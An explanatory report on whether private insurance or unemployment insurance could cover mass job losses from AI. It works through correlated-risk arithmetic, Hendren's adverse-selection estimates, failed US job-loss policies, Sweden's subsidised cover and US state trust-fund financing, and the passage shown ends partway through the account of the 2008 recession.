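# Can insurance cover job losses from AI when many workers lose their jobs at once?

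## Why losses that strike together are hard to insure

With insurance, many people each pay a small, certain sum so that the few who suffer a loss can receive a large one. This works well for house fires and car crashes, which affect a minority of policyholders each year. It works less well for job loss, because many people tend to lose their jobs at the same time. Private insurers sell little cover against job loss, and in most rich countries the state carries the risk instead through unemployment insurance (UI), which pays workers cash to replace part of their wages for a limited time after they lose a job.

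AI could make waves of job losses larger. AI systems can now do a good deal of the work of programmers, analysts and clerks, and if employers in many places hand that work over within the same few years, many people could be displaced. Displacement means losing a job because nobody wants a person to do the work any longer, regardless of the worker's conduct.

Governments, insurers and investors already have tools that might help. Some pay workers directly. Besides unemployment insurance (UI), the United States has had Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which gave benefits and training to people who lost jobs to foreign trade, and wage insurance, which makes up part of the gap when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Other tools were developed for disasters, such as catastrophe bonds, which insurers use to pass hurricane risk to investors. Economists have also proposed securities whose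 value would follow wages or employment, and prediction markets let people bet on the unemployment rate. For each of these tools, it matters who pays, what event triggers the payment, how closely the payment matches the worker's loss, and whether there would be enough money if millions of people claimed at once. For ordinary insurance, the main difficulty is having enough money.

### What a pool can and cannot smooth

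If a worker earning $60,000 a year has a 5% chance of losing her job in the next twelve months, a policy that would replace half her pay for a year costs the insurer $1,500 on average (5% of $30,000). The insurer must charge at least this much as a premium (the price of the cover), before adding anything for staff, profit or a safety margin. An insurer that sold only her policy would be gambling, since it would owe either nothing or twenty times the premium. Pooling a million such policies removes almost all of this risk if the workers' job losses are unrelated. About 50,000 of them will claim, and the insurer will pay out very close to the $1.5 billion it collected, without needing to know in advance who will claim.

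How close "very close" is depends on three numbers. Let p be the chance that any one person suffers the loss, N the number of people in the pool, and r the correlation between any two of them. Correlation here runs from 0, where one person's loss is no guide to another's, up to 1, where either everybody loses or nobody does. Score each person 1 for a loss and 0 for none. One person's score has variance p(1 − p), and any pair of scores has covariance r × p(1 − p). The variance of the pool's total is then the sum of N single terms and N(N − 1) pair terms. Divide by N² and the result is the variance of the average, which is to say of the share of the pool that claims:

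p(1 − p) × [1/N + (1 − 1/N) × r]

As the pool grows, the 1/N part of the variance shrinks, but the part containing r does not. The standard deviation of the loss rate is the square root of that variance, and it roughly measures how far a typical year strays from the average. With p at 5%, the standard deviation is as follows, in percentage points.

| People in the pool | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.05 |
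|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.18 | 3.07 | 5.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.22 | 2.19 | 4.88 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 2.18 | 4.87 |

If job losses are uncorrelated, the loss rate in a pool of a million people barely moves from 5%. With a correlation r of 0.05, the typical miss is about 4.9 points, nearly as large as the average, and enlarging the pool from ten thousand people to a million barely reduces it. However large it grows, a correlated pool is no more predictable than a pool of 1/r independent people, which is twenty people when r is 0.05.

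With a correlation of only 0.05, the chance that a given worker loses her job rises from 5% to nearly 10% if another given worker in the pool loses his. For example, this correlation would arise if 3.4% of workers lost their jobs in each of nine ordinary years out of ten and 19.6% did in the one bad year. The average is still 5%, so the bare cost of the policy is unchanged. This is a correlated risk, which means that it strikes many insured people at the same time, so a larger pool does not make the total loss predictable.

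The insurer has to be able to pay in the bad year, and for that it needs capital, meaning money over and above the premiums. In the uncorrelated pool of a million, even a year three standard deviations worse than average brings only about 650 extra claims, or $20 million. Twenty dollars of capital per policy would cover it. In the correlated pool the bad year brings 196,000 claims and a bill of $5.9 billion, which is $4.4 billion more than the premiums. So each $1,500 policy now needs about $4,400 of capital behind it. Suppose the investors who put up that capital want 8% a year for the risk of losing it. That adds some $350 to every policy, close to a quarter of the bare premium, and the worker gets nothing extra for it. (The bad year may also come first, before the insurer has built up anything.)

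Insurers can pass some of this risk on by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. A reinsurer can cover hurricanes in Florida because it also covers earthquakes in Japan and floods in Germany, which are independent of one another. Reinsurance is pooling at a higher level, so the same formula applies. It helps when losses are correlated within a region but independent between regions. When losses are correlated everywhere, the reinsurer faces the same problem as the insurer, and the remaining option is a government backstop, a promise to pay losses above what private insurers can bear.

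After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, they quickly restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026). Building projects stalled because lenders required the cover, and the US government had to provide subsidised insurance and reinsurance. Trout works for a start-up that insures AI risks and is mostly optimistic about insurance, but concedes that pooling does little for rare and very large losses. The essay is about the liability of AI companies, not jobs, but the same limit on capital applies to both.

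### Selection, behaviour and mismatch

Correlated losses would be a problem even if insurers knew each worker's risk, and they don't. Suppose half the workers in a pool have a 2% chance of losing their jobs and half have an 8% chance. The workers know which group they are in, but the insurer can't tell, so it charges everyone the average fair price of $1,500. Many of the safer workers decline, because a fair price for them would be $600. The remaining pool is riskier, so the insurer has to raise the price towards $2,400, and more people leave. This is called adverse selection, and there is evidence that workers' private knowledge of their own risk is a large part of why so few firms sell job-loss insurance. AI seems likely to make the problem worse. For example, an accounts clerk who has spent months helping her employer test an AI agent on invoices knows things about her prospects that an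 insurer's form won't capture.

Moral hazard is a change in behaviour that comes from having insurance, such as searching less hard for a new job while receiving payments. Insurers normally try to limit it, and they often reduce the underlying risk too. Trout points to fire insurers who pushed for brick houses in eighteenth-century Philadelphia, and to workers' compensation in the United States, where injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945 after the law made employers liable and insurers sent in inspectors. Insurers have far fewer ways to reduce job losses from AI. The worker who holds the policy doesn't decide whether her employer buys the software, and she has no safeguard comparable to building in brick. Retraining might help, but it is hard to know what to retrain for.

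One way to avoid both selection and moral hazard is to tie payment to a published number, such as the national unemployment rate, instead of to an individual's job loss. The contract pays when the number crosses a set level. That level is the trigger, the condition that must be met before a policy, security or programme pays. No worker can raise the national unemployment rate by slacking off, and nobody has much private knowledge of it. But such a contract carries basis risk, the chance that a payment tied to an index does not match the loss a person has suffered. If the contract pays at 6% unemployment and a translator loses all her clients while the rate is 4%, she gets nothing. If the rate reaches 6%, a nurse with the same contract gets paid even if she never missed a shift. Switching from individual policies to index contracts also does not reduce the total bill in a bad year.

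### Neither a hurricane nor a recession

Insurers have long experience with hurricanes, and governments have long experience with recessions. Job losses from AI could differ from both in ways that mostly make them harder to insure. AI has not yet caused mass job losses, so what follows is based on reasoning about the risk rather than on past cases.

A hurricane ruins a particular stretch of coast in a day, and then people rebuild. A recession reaches further, but it also ends, and much of the demand for workers returns with the recovery, which lets a government borrow to pay benefits and repay the debt afterwards. By contrast, a worker whose occupation is no longer in demand may never earn her old wage again. Her loss is then the gap in pay over the rest of her working life, and a policy that replaces half her salary for one year covers a small part of it. Covering more of the loss means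 longer claims, so insurers need more capital for the same number of policies.

Displacement may also come slowly. Gao and Huang (2026) argue in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* that AI takes over occupations one activity at a time rather than all at once. They broke 923 occupations into 2,087 work activities and had four AI models score each activity for whether AI could do it and how much harm a failure would cause. They put a low cap on the automation score of activities where a mistake could lead to serious litigation, and a cap of zero on those where it could injure someone. Data scientists scored near the top, at about 0.70 on a scale where 1 is full automation, and manual trades and high-stakes care work scored near the bottom. The scores are not observed job losses, and they came from open 2024 models that are well behind what employers can buy now. The ranking of occupations is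 probably more reliable than the scores themselves.

Slow job losses are easier for a public programme to cover, because the costs are spread over several years and there is time to raise taxes. They are harder to insure privately, because job-loss cover would normally run for a year at a time. As the risk to, say, paralegals became plain, insurers would raise the price at each renewal or stop offering the policy, and the paralegals who felt most threatened would be the keenest to buy. An annual policy protects against a surprise this year, but not against a decline that everybody can see coming. Slow losses also lack the specific date that a payout trigger needs.

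Spreading risk across regions also works less well for job losses from AI. Reinsurers can balance risks in Florida against risks in Japan only if losses in the two places are largely independent. A new AI model goes on sale in Ohio and Osaka at the same time and affects the same occupations in both. An insurer could still spread its risk across occupations by selling to roofers as well as programmers, but roofers have little reason to pay for programmers' risk.

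The size of the loss may depend as much on customers as on the technology. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a labour market of 300 people and 25 firms in which AI systems apply for jobs. When AI cost 70% of the human wage, unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points. The rise nearly disappeared when customers bought much more as the firms expanded, and reached 7.2 points when they did not. The parameters are stylised, so the numbers don't carry over to any real economy, but the distinction between firing and not hiring does. In the main run, reduced hiring accounted for 5.0 of the 12.2 people left without work. When AI cost exactly as much as a person, firms dismissed nobody, yet unemployment rose by 9.2 points because AI applicants won the openings. A job-loss policy pays people who lose a job, so someone who leaves college and is never hired has no policy to claim on.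 Under the usual definitions, that person hasn't been displaced either.

Mass job losses from AI might be easier to insure than those from a recession in one respect. A recession makes nearly everyone poorer, while mass displacement by AI could make the firms that save on wages, and those that sell the AI, much richer, so some investors may be well placed to take on the workers' risk.

The lack of loss data may be a weaker objection than it looks, though it is usually the first one people raise. Trout notes that every new risk starts without a loss history. In the 1970s, insurers of nuclear plants had hardly any accidents to go on, but they put the chance of a serious one at about 1 in 400 reactor-years, which was the right order of magnitude. A government report of the time had estimated 1 in 20,000. This is encouraging for estimating p, the probability of a loss, but less so for r, the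 correlation between losses. The nuclear business was manageable partly because an accident at one reactor did not mean accidents at all the others.

### How much displacement there has been

As of December 2026, the main US statistics showed nothing like mass job losses. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, or 6.9 million people, down from 4.5% a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) series in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month but had added a net total of roughly 760,000 over the previous twelve months.

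The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and labour force participation fell over the same year from 62.5% to 61.8%. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes the November fall in unemployment to people leaving the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by 1 million over the year. But the economist Guy Berger argues in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026) that the labour force is probably not shrinking yet, and points out that the share of prime-age adults in work held steady at 80.7%. One would expect that share to fall if AI were pushing large numbers of people in mid-career out of work altogether.

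Employers' announcements give a different impression. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off staff find new jobs, tallies the job cuts that US-based employers announce. Its count for the first eleven months of 2026 was 692,510, which is 41% lower than in the same months of 2025 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). But the number of cuts that employers attributed to AI rose 160% over the same period to 142,393, or 21% of all announced cuts, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网 (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). That is two-thirds of the 214,218 AI-attributed cuts the firm has counted since it began tracking them in 2023. The count varies widely from month to month. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November, more than sixteen times the October figure.

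Technology companies announced 26% of all job cuts in 2026 and California employers 20%, according to Blumenfeld, though those shares cover cuts for every reason, not only AI. There are signs that AI-related cuts are spreading beyond technology. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes the firm's Andy Challenger as saying that consumer product makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were citing AI in November.

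These counts record plans, which may take years to carry out. Procter & Gamble's plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30%, for example, runs to 2030. The counts also rely on the reason the employer gives, and shareholders respond better to a reorganisation around AI than to an admission that the firm hired too many people in 2021. Critics call blaming AI for such cuts "AI washing". The counts can also be too low, because they miss posts that firms quietly leave unfilled.

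Studies that look beyond the stated reasons for job cuts have mostly found little effect from AI. Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (October 2025) concluded that the mix of occupations was changing somewhat faster than in earlier periods, but that this had begun before AI came into wide use. It also found that an occupation's exposure to AI was unrelated to changes in its employment or unemployment. AI models have improved a great deal since then.

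*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for an earlier cause. It uses states' monthly reports of unemployment insurance claims, from January 2015 to October 2025, to estimate how likely workers in each broad occupation were to be claiming. It then compares occupations by exposure, the share of their tasks that a large language model could affect, which runs from 0.07 in construction to 0.74 in computing. Workers in exposed occupations usually have a 20% to 80% lower risk of claiming. That advantage began to shrink sharply in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT came out in November, and was gone in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. After the release, the risk in exposed occupations levelled off when one would have expected it to keep climbing.

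Their preferred explanation is interest rates. The narrowing follows the US Federal Reserve's rate, which began rising eight months before ChatGPT's release. When their model lets occupations exposed to AI react more strongly to interest rates, the period after ChatGPT explains almost nothing more. Without interest rates in the model, the same data show a large apparent effect of AI, so studies that simply compare before and after November 2022 may be misleading.

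The result has limits, some of which Frank and colleagues acknowledge. Claims cover only people who had a job and qualify for benefits, so they miss new graduates. The team therefore examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles and found that people who graduated from 2021 onward were entering exposed occupations at lower rates than earlier cohorts, a difference that also appeared before ChatGPT. In a few states, including California and Washington, risk for computing workers rose after ChatGPT's release. Frank and colleagues cite other studies that found falling employment among young workers in exposed occupations, and several, including a large Danish one, that found no measurable effect on earnings. The team's claims data stop in October 2025, before the year in which most of the AI-attributed cuts came.

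Risk rose at about the same time in 2022 in office administration, business and finance, engineering and computing. That is a problem for an insurer whatever the cause, because it means r was above zero before AI had done much. Cover that paid only for jobs lost to AI would also require someone to establish the cause of each loss, when specialists with millions of records still cannot agree on the cause for whole occupations. Expectations make the cause even harder to establish. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) notes that a firm may stop hiring because of what it thinks AI will do, well before it has installed any.

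### A scenario with round numbers

The same example can be used to test whether each arrangement could cope. Suppose that 8 million US workers, each earning $60,000 a year, lose their jobs within two years. Replacing half their pay for one year would cost $240 billion (8 million times $30,000). This is not a forecast, and 8 million is about 37 times the total number of job cuts that employers have attributed to AI since 2023.

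The round numbers are reasonably close to the official ones. Private-sector workers earned an average of $38.10 an hour for a 34.4-hour week in November 2026, or about $68,000 over 52 weeks. High earners pull that mean up, so $60,000 is a fair figure for an ordinary worker, though perhaps low for the programmers and analysts whom AI might reach first. At $68,000, the bill would be about $273 billion. If half of the 8 million found new work after six months and stopped claiming, the bill at the original $60,000 wage would drop to $180 billion.

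The 6.9 million people already unemployed make up 4.0% of the labour force, which is therefore a little over 170 million people. If 8 million workers lost their jobs, that would be close to one employed person in twenty. If nobody found a new job or stopped looking for one, the unemployment rate would rise from 4.0% to about 8.7%.

If everyone in work shared the $240 billion, each would pay roughly $1,460, or $730 a year for two years. A country could afford that. But a private insurer cannot know in which two years it will need the money, so it would have to keep the money ready every year or find investors willing to do so. The sum is more than seven times the loss that drove insurers out of terrorism cover in 2001.

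## Private job-loss policies

Workers in the United States have had few places to buy more protection than state unemployment insurance gives them. At least three companies have sold job-loss policies directly to workers since 2008, and all three stopped taking new customers. Workers paid the premiums, and the policies paid out when they lost their jobs through no fault of their own.

### Three American products

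PayCheck Guardian, a private job-loss policy, went on sale in the spring of 2008. Its founder, the insurance veteran John Hartline, knew that people expecting a layoff would rush to buy, so he made customers hold a policy for four months before they could claim. His reinsurer, Munich American Reassurance, forced him to stop writing policies in April 2009, according to a New York Times article quoted in DaveinHackensack (2009), *Sometimes You're lucky to have Your Business Idea Shot Down*. Industry consultants blamed adverse selection. They may have been right, but the recession would also explain it, because even ordinary customers would have made many claims that year. The unemployment rate rose from 5.0% in April 2008 to 9.0% a year later, according to official figures in Narine (2016), *Modeling the Unemployment Risk in Insurance Products*.

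IncomeAssure followed in August 2011. It topped up state unemployment benefits to half of a customer's former pay for up to 24 weeks. In an example from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Insurance helps with being out of work*, a Pennsylvania executive earning $100,000 would get $2,483 a month from the state and $1,684 from IncomeAssure, for a premium of $113.37 a month. Prices varied by state, income and industry. A New Jersey executive earning $90,000 would pay a monthly premium of $42.75 if they worked in health care and $186.80 if they worked in construction.

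IncomeAssure did not cover people at small companies, contract workers or anyone with good reason to expect a layoff, and buyers had to wait six months for cover to begin. In New Jersey and Pennsylvania, it offered nothing to people earning less than about $60,000, because state benefits already replaced half their pay. The worker earning $60,000 in the illustrative scenario would have been on the borderline of eligibility in those two states.

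The cover was expensive. The Pennsylvania executive would pay $1,360 a year for a benefit worth at most about $9,300, a fair price only if she had a 15% chance of losing her job and staying out of work for the full 24 weeks. Only about 3% of workers lose a job involuntarily in a typical year. The Harvard economist Nathaniel Hendren, in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance* (2017), roughly calculates that IncomeAssure's price exceeded the expected cost of claims by over 500%. Critics also complained that the company's marketing hid how much of the promised half-pay came from the state. By 2016 its wording, quoted in The Billfold's *A Private Unemployment Insurance Update* (2016), did mention the state's share.

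Few people bought the policy, and within months of the launch the six-person company had laid off everyone but its chief executive and the mathematician who devised its pricing. The broker SterlingRisk kept the policy going, with Great American Insurance backing it, and it had about 1,000 active policyholders in 2016, according to The American Genius. By then it had paid a little over $1 million in claims. SterlingRisk's chairman said the firm could not find a cost-effective way to tell people the product existed, and the policy closed to new applicants in late 2018. Montshire Advisors (2021) later bought the intellectual property and announced that it was starting talks with insurers.

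SafetyNet was smaller and cheaper. It came from CUNA Mutual, a Wisconsin company that mostly insures credit union members, and it paid a lump sum after a layoff or a disability. According to Eisenberg's *An Insurance Policy That Kicks in After Unemployment*, $5 a month bought $1,500 of cover and $30 a month bought $9,000. Sales began in Wisconsin in 2016, and SafetyNet (2018) listed eight states by July of that year. The policy did not pay people who quit, retired, lost their jobs for misconduct, or bought it after their employers had told them of the layoff. It also excluded job losses in the first 30 days, a period SafetyNet later extended to 90.

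At each of these prices, a year's premium came to 4% of the payout. If about 3% of customers lost their jobs each year, that left roughly one percentage point for disability claims, staff and profit, and almost no room for customers who were likelier than average to claim. Eisenberg gives an example of one, as an illustration of how useful the product was. Steve Millen signed up for the $20-a-month version when he heard rumours that his company might be in danger. The company closed that December, and he received $6,000. (The exclusion for known layoffs didn't stop him, since a rumour is not a notice.)

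SafetyNet no longer accepts new customers either, according to Finder. The reason is unclear, though such thin margins would be enough to explain it. The same insurance group still sells job-loss cover under its TruStage brand. Polly's *Get Financial Support When the Unexpected Happens* advertises a TruStage policy, available in 24 states and the District of Columbia, that pays a lump sum for a layoff or disability after a 30-day wait. The policy excludes self-employed and contract workers.

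Polly markets the policy partly as a way to avoid missing loan payments, and job-loss cover has been sold for longer as an add-on to loans. Narine notes that credit card insurance typically includes it alongside life and disability cover. Star Tribune's *Unemployment insurance grows* describes an IT worker who bought it with a car loan, lost her job in November 2008 and saved about $700 a month in payments. Selection is probably less of a problem for this kind of cover, because someone who expects to lose her job is less likely to take out a car loan. But it covers only the loan payment, which is usually a small part of the lost wage.

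### What workers know about their own jobs

Hendren's study is the most thorough attempt to explain why nobody has built a lasting market for private job-loss insurance. He uses 26,640 answers from the US Health and Retirement Study, collected between 1992 and 2013. The survey asks workers over 50 and their spouses for the percentage chance that they will lose their job in the next 12 months. It interviews them again about two years later, so he can check whether they did.

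People's estimates of their own chance of losing their job were inaccurate, but they still help predict who will lose one. The average estimate was 15.7%, while only 3.1% of people lost their jobs. A large group said zero, and 1.9% of them lost their jobs. Each extra ten points of stated chance was associated with about 0.8 points of extra actual risk. The relationship holds after Hendren accounts for industry, occupation, pay, time in the job, age, sex and region, which is more than IncomeAssure used to set its prices. So if two workers look identical to an insurer and one says 50% while the other says zero, the first is about four points more likely to lose her job, which is a big difference when the average risk is 3.1%.

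People also act on what they know about their risk of job loss. When workers put their chance of losing their job above 50%, their spouses were about two percentage points more likely to take a job than the spouses of workers who put it at zero, compared with a normal rate of 3.9%. In a second survey, which also covers younger households, families cut food spending by 2.7% in the year before the head of the household became unemployed, although their income had not yet fallen. People who cut spending because they fear a layoff would presumably buy insurance too.

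Hendren then works out what this knowledge does to the price. Suppose a policy pays $1 if a worker loses her job, and she pays for it out of her wages if she keeps it. If her risk is p, the fair price is the odds of job loss, p/(1 − p). But everyone with a higher risk than hers will want the policy at that price too, so the insurer has to charge for the average risk of all the people at or above p. Call that average A. The insurer's break-even price, as a multiple of her own fair price, is

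T(p) = [A/(1 − A)] × [(1 − p)/p]

Hendren calls T(p) the pooled price ratio, and T(p) − 1 is the markup a worker would have to accept. In the earlier example, half the workers had a 2% risk and half had 8%. For a safer worker, A is 5% and T is 2.58, so she would have to pay 158% more than her fair price. The riskier workers face no markup, because nobody in the pool is riskier, and they could go on insuring one another. Real workforces rarely divide into two such groups. Hendren's estimates suggest that a small group, perhaps a tenth of workers, has a very high chance of losing their jobs, and those people push up the price for everyone at lower risk.

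A market can exist only if someone, at some level of risk, would pay the markup for that level. Hendren estimates the markup in two ways. First, he assumes only that people's survey answers contain no information beyond their true beliefs and that those beliefs are right on average, and finds that the average markup across workers is at least 77%. Second, he assumes a particular pattern of errors in the answers, which lets him reconstruct the whole distribution of risk. He then estimates that an insurer that knew this distribution and priced accordingly would need a markup of at least 336% to break even.

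Workers would pay much less than 336% above the fair price. Food spending falls by about 7% when the head of a household becomes unemployed. Hendren raises this to 9% because households cut some of their spending before the job loss. Using a standard measure of risk aversion, Hendren then estimates that workers would pay about 20% above the fair price. By this method, even the most willing buyers would pay less than 60% above it. Estimates based on how families prepare for job loss, such as by saving or having a spouse start work, are about 60%, or around 90% under stronger assumptions.

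Those highest figures are above the 77% floor, so the floor alone doesn't rule out a market. Hendren's conclusion that no price would be profitable relies heavily on the 336% figure, which depends on the assumption about errors. However, most of his estimates of what workers would pay are below the floor. IncomeAssure also charged a very high markup and sold about 1,000 policies.

He also tests the usual remedies. A six-month waiting period lowers the floor to 58%. Selling only to people with more than five years in their job raises it to 110%, because the few workers at risk differ more from the many who are safe. Moral hazard can't explain the missing market by itself, since a very small policy would barely change anyone's behaviour. He also doesn't think state UI is crowding out private insurers. Without it, workers might pay a markup up to three times as large, but that would still be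 below the floor.

A private market could in principle work if workers were pessimistic enough about losing their jobs. Hendren calculates that they would have to think job loss 5.7 times as likely as it is. The average survey answer was about five times the true rate, so a market might be close to viable if people believed their answers. Hendren treats the answers as noise because people tend to overstate small probabilities in surveys, and the sales record suggests he is right.

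### Subsidised choice in Sweden

Sweden is a useful test because workers there can choose whether to add to their basic unemployment cover. *Choice in Insurance Markets* (Hendren, Landais and Spinnewijn, 2021) describes Sweden's compulsory flat benefit, which replaced only about 22% of the average salary in 2019. Workers can add public cover that replaces 80% of their earnings up to a cap, for a premium that the state heavily subsidises. Only Denmark, Finland and Iceland have similar systems.

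Hendren and colleagues find severe adverse selection in unemployment insurance, as Hendren did in the American data, but they find that offering a choice of cover can still be worthwhile. Their framework builds on *Risk-based Selection in Unemployment Insurance* (Landais, Nekoei and colleagues, 2017), which examines how changing the price and level of cover affects welfare. People with the same risk differ in how much they value insurance, and a choice lets those who value it most buy more. The benefit shrinks if these buyers would also change their behaviour most once insured.

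Giving workers this choice only works with large subsidies. In the pool where half the workers have a 2% chance of losing their job and half have an 8% chance, the safer half would buy cover for half their pay at $600 a year. The average policy costs $1,500, so selling to everyone at $600 would take $900 of public money per policy. Taxpayers cover much of the cost of the Swedish system, so it is consistent with Hendren's finding that no price would be profitable.

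Sweden also has a large private market, mostly through trade unions. In 2017, about half the active labour force had extra income insurance through a union, covering pay above the public cap. Workers get this cover by belonging to a union, which probably limits selection, because most people don't join a union as soon as they hear rumours of layoffs. The few companies that sell similar policies to non-members appear to have few customers. In the United States, unions and employers provided private top-up cover to only 2% of the workforce in 1997.

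### Private knowledge and a common shock

A 2016 column in PropertyCasualty360 called unemployment "uninsurable" because people at higher risk of losing their jobs would be more likely to buy coverage, nobody could define the maximum loss, and insurers could not limit their losses in a depression. The first problem is the obstacle Hendren identified, and it would prevent a market even if layoffs were independent. The other two concern the risk of many workers losing their jobs at once.

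Hendren considers correlation and largely dismisses it. In his data, the calendar year explains only 0.19% of the variation in who loses a job. This share is in effect r in the earlier formula, the correlation between two workers' losses. With an average risk of 3.1%, the loss rate in even the largest pool typically differs from the average by about 0.75 percentage points. To survive a year in which the loss rate exceeds the average by three times that much, an insurer replacing half of a $60,000 salary would need about $680 of capital per policy. Paying investors an 8% return on that capital adds $54, or about 6%, to a bare premium of $930. Selection, at 336%, was by far the bigger obstacle in the period Hendren studied.

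In the illustrative scenario, 8 million workers lose their jobs within two years, which would raise the yearly rate of job loss from about 3.1% to 5.5%. The rate would be more than three standard deviations above average in both years. Hendren suggests that insurers could avoid such risks by tying contracts to the national unemployment rate and covering only the part of the risk that doesn't move with it. This would protect insurers but leave workers with little cover against mass job losses.

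If all of the roughly 166 million employed Americans held SafetyNet's policy, which pays $9,000, they would pay about $60 billion a year in premiums. Ordinary job losses would cost the insurer $46 billion a year, and the scenario's 4 million extra claims a year would cost another $36 billion. That would leave the insurer about $22 billion short each year before it paid any disability claims. The $9,000 benefit is also less than a third of the $30,000 needed to replace half a worker's pay for a year.

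A common shock could make private knowledge matter less, depending on how it changes people's risks. Suppose AI adds ten percentage points to everyone's risk in the example pool, so the 2% and 8% workers become 12% and 18% workers. The markup for the safer group falls from 158% to 29%, which many of them might pay. If AI instead triples each person's risk, to 6% and 24%, the average is the same 15% but the markup rises to 176%. Hendren's data show something like the first pattern. The lower bound on the markup is 47% for workers with less than five years in their job, who lose jobs more often, and 110% for the rest.

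For AI, the second pattern seems more likely, at least early on. Insurers can see a customer's occupation and set premiums accordingly, but they can't see which of two accountancy firms is about to hand its bookkeeping to an AI system, while the staff often can. Hendren thinks it plausible that employers also know much of what workers know, and asks why they don't insure their own staff through severance pay. He suggests one reason may be that layoffs at a single firm tend to happen together, so the employer faces correlated losses too.

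Workers' private knowledge of their own layoff risk would give them much less advantage over insurers once everyone could see that a whole occupation was disappearing, but by then the cover would be very expensive. At a 15% annual risk of job loss, insuring half of a $60,000 salary for a year would require a premium of $4,500 just to cover expected claims. Insurers would also need to charge for the capital they hold in case layoffs exceed expectations.

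### A policy against AI

In May 2025 Singularity, a start-up backed by the investor Y Combinator, announced a policy specifically for workers who lose their jobs to AI. According to Artemis' *Artificial intelligence taken your job?*, the policy, SingularityShield Income Cover, would pay only if the company's own AI-Displacement Risk Index rose above an agreed threshold and the worker lost her job involuntarily, with a separation notice as proof. It would then pay up to 50% of her net pay on each payday for an agreed term of three, six or twelve months.

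The announcement described a plan more than a working insurance product. Singularity said it would partner with insurers and reinsurers, such as the Lloyd's of London insurance market and licensed US insurers, and would first offer cover to knowledge workers in the United Kingdom and the United States. A policy like this needs an insurer behind it to provide the capital for claims, but Artemis named none that had agreed to carry the risk. It also reported no premium, no policy sold and no claim paid.

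With an index, the seller and the policyholder do not have to argue over whether AI caused a particular layoff. Singularity said it would build the index from company filings, earnings calls, official statistics and market signals, and would publish the weightings. But the seller has a conflict of interest, because it calculates the index and saves money whenever the index stays below the threshold.

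The second trigger prevents payments to people who still have jobs, so the remaining basis risk is that a worker loses her job to AI before the index crosses its threshold and gets nothing. Adverse selection also remains, because a worker who knows that her employer plans to replace her team has more reason to buy cover than other workers do.

The index trigger also concentrates the insurer's losses in the worst years. In the earlier example, 3.4% of workers lose their jobs in nine years out of ten and 19.6% do in the tenth. If the index crosses its threshold only in the tenth, a policy paying $30,000 pays nothing in the other nine years and costs the insurer an average of $588 a year. In the bad year the insurer pays an average of $5,880 per policy, so if the premium only covers expected claims, it needs about $5,300 of capital on top of the $588 premium. At 8% a year that capital costs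 about $420, which adds 72% to the premium, compared with about a quarter for a policy that pays in every year. Hendren advised insurers to exclude the part of the risk that moves with the whole economy, which is almost all of what SingularityShield would cover.

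## Unemployment insurance in the 2008 and 2020 downturns

In the United States, unemployment insurance (UI) covers the economy-wide job losses that Hendren advised private insurers to leave out. Many states' UI funds ran out of money after 2008 and again in 2020, but workers kept getting benefits because the states could borrow from the federal government and tax employers later.

### Where the money comes from

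Each state runs its own unemployment insurance programme within federal rules and keeps its own trust fund, an account at the US Treasury that takes in taxes and pays out benefits. Employers pay nearly all of the tax, which applies only to the first part of each worker's annual wages. In Wisconsin it applies to the first $14,000, and more than half of employers paid a rate below 2% in 2025, according to WWIS Radio's *WI Unemployment Insurance Trust Fund offered lower rates in 2025*. Those employers paid less than $280 per worker that year.

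An employer's unemployment insurance tax rate rises with its layoffs, because states charge more to firms whose former staff have drawn more in benefits. Rates also go up when a state's unemployment fund runs low. Wisconsin sets each year's tax schedule by the size of its fund the previous June, according to WisPolitics' *State's UI Trust Fund had more than $2.1B to end 2025* (2026). Colorado began charging employers a solvency surcharge in 2024 and is keeping it through 2026, according to the State of Colorado. But states cap the rate, so further layoffs don't raise it for a firm already paying the maximum. The tax also applies only to the staff a firm still has, so a company that replaces most of its clerks with an AI system pays a higher rate on a much smaller payroll.

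Federal law doesn't set how much states must save for unemployment benefits. Under the minimum standard in the U.S. Department of Labor's *State Unemployment Insurance Trust Fund Solvency Report 2026*, a state's fund should be able to pay a year of benefits at the average cost of the three most expensive years in the last twenty. The number of states meeting this standard fell from 31 at the start of 2020 to 18 at the start of 2026. Low reserves also keep benefits down, because legislators hesitate to raise them when the fund is weak. Economists argued this in 1966, and the Niskanen Center argued it again in *Back to the Base-ics*.

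A state that empties its unemployment fund can borrow from the federal government. If it hasn't repaid the loan after about two years, the federal payroll tax on every employer in the state rises from the normal 0.6% to 0.9%, then by another 0.3 percentage points each year until the state clears the debt. Employers in California, which still owes money from the pandemic, paid 1.8% for 2025.

Most states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks. A permanent programme called Extended Benefits can add 13 or 20 weeks in a state where unemployment is high and rising, and states normally split the cost with the federal government. Its basic trigger requires the insured unemployment rate, meaning claimants as a share of workers in covered jobs, to be at least 5% and at least 20% above its average for the same weeks of the previous two years. In recessions Congress has usually added temporary federal benefits,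 as the Congressional Research Service describes in *Unemployment Insurance* (2025).

### The recession after 2008

Unemployment reached 10% in October 2009, twice its level when the recession began. About 14 million people started drawing state benefits in 2009. Annual spending on benefits rose from a little over $30 billion before the recession to more than $150 billion in fiscal 2010, and the federal government paid for much of the increase. In July 2008 Congress created a temporary programme of extra weeks, which together with Extended Benefits eventually let workers in the worst-hit states claim for up to 99 weeks. In 2009 Congress also added $25 a week to every payment.

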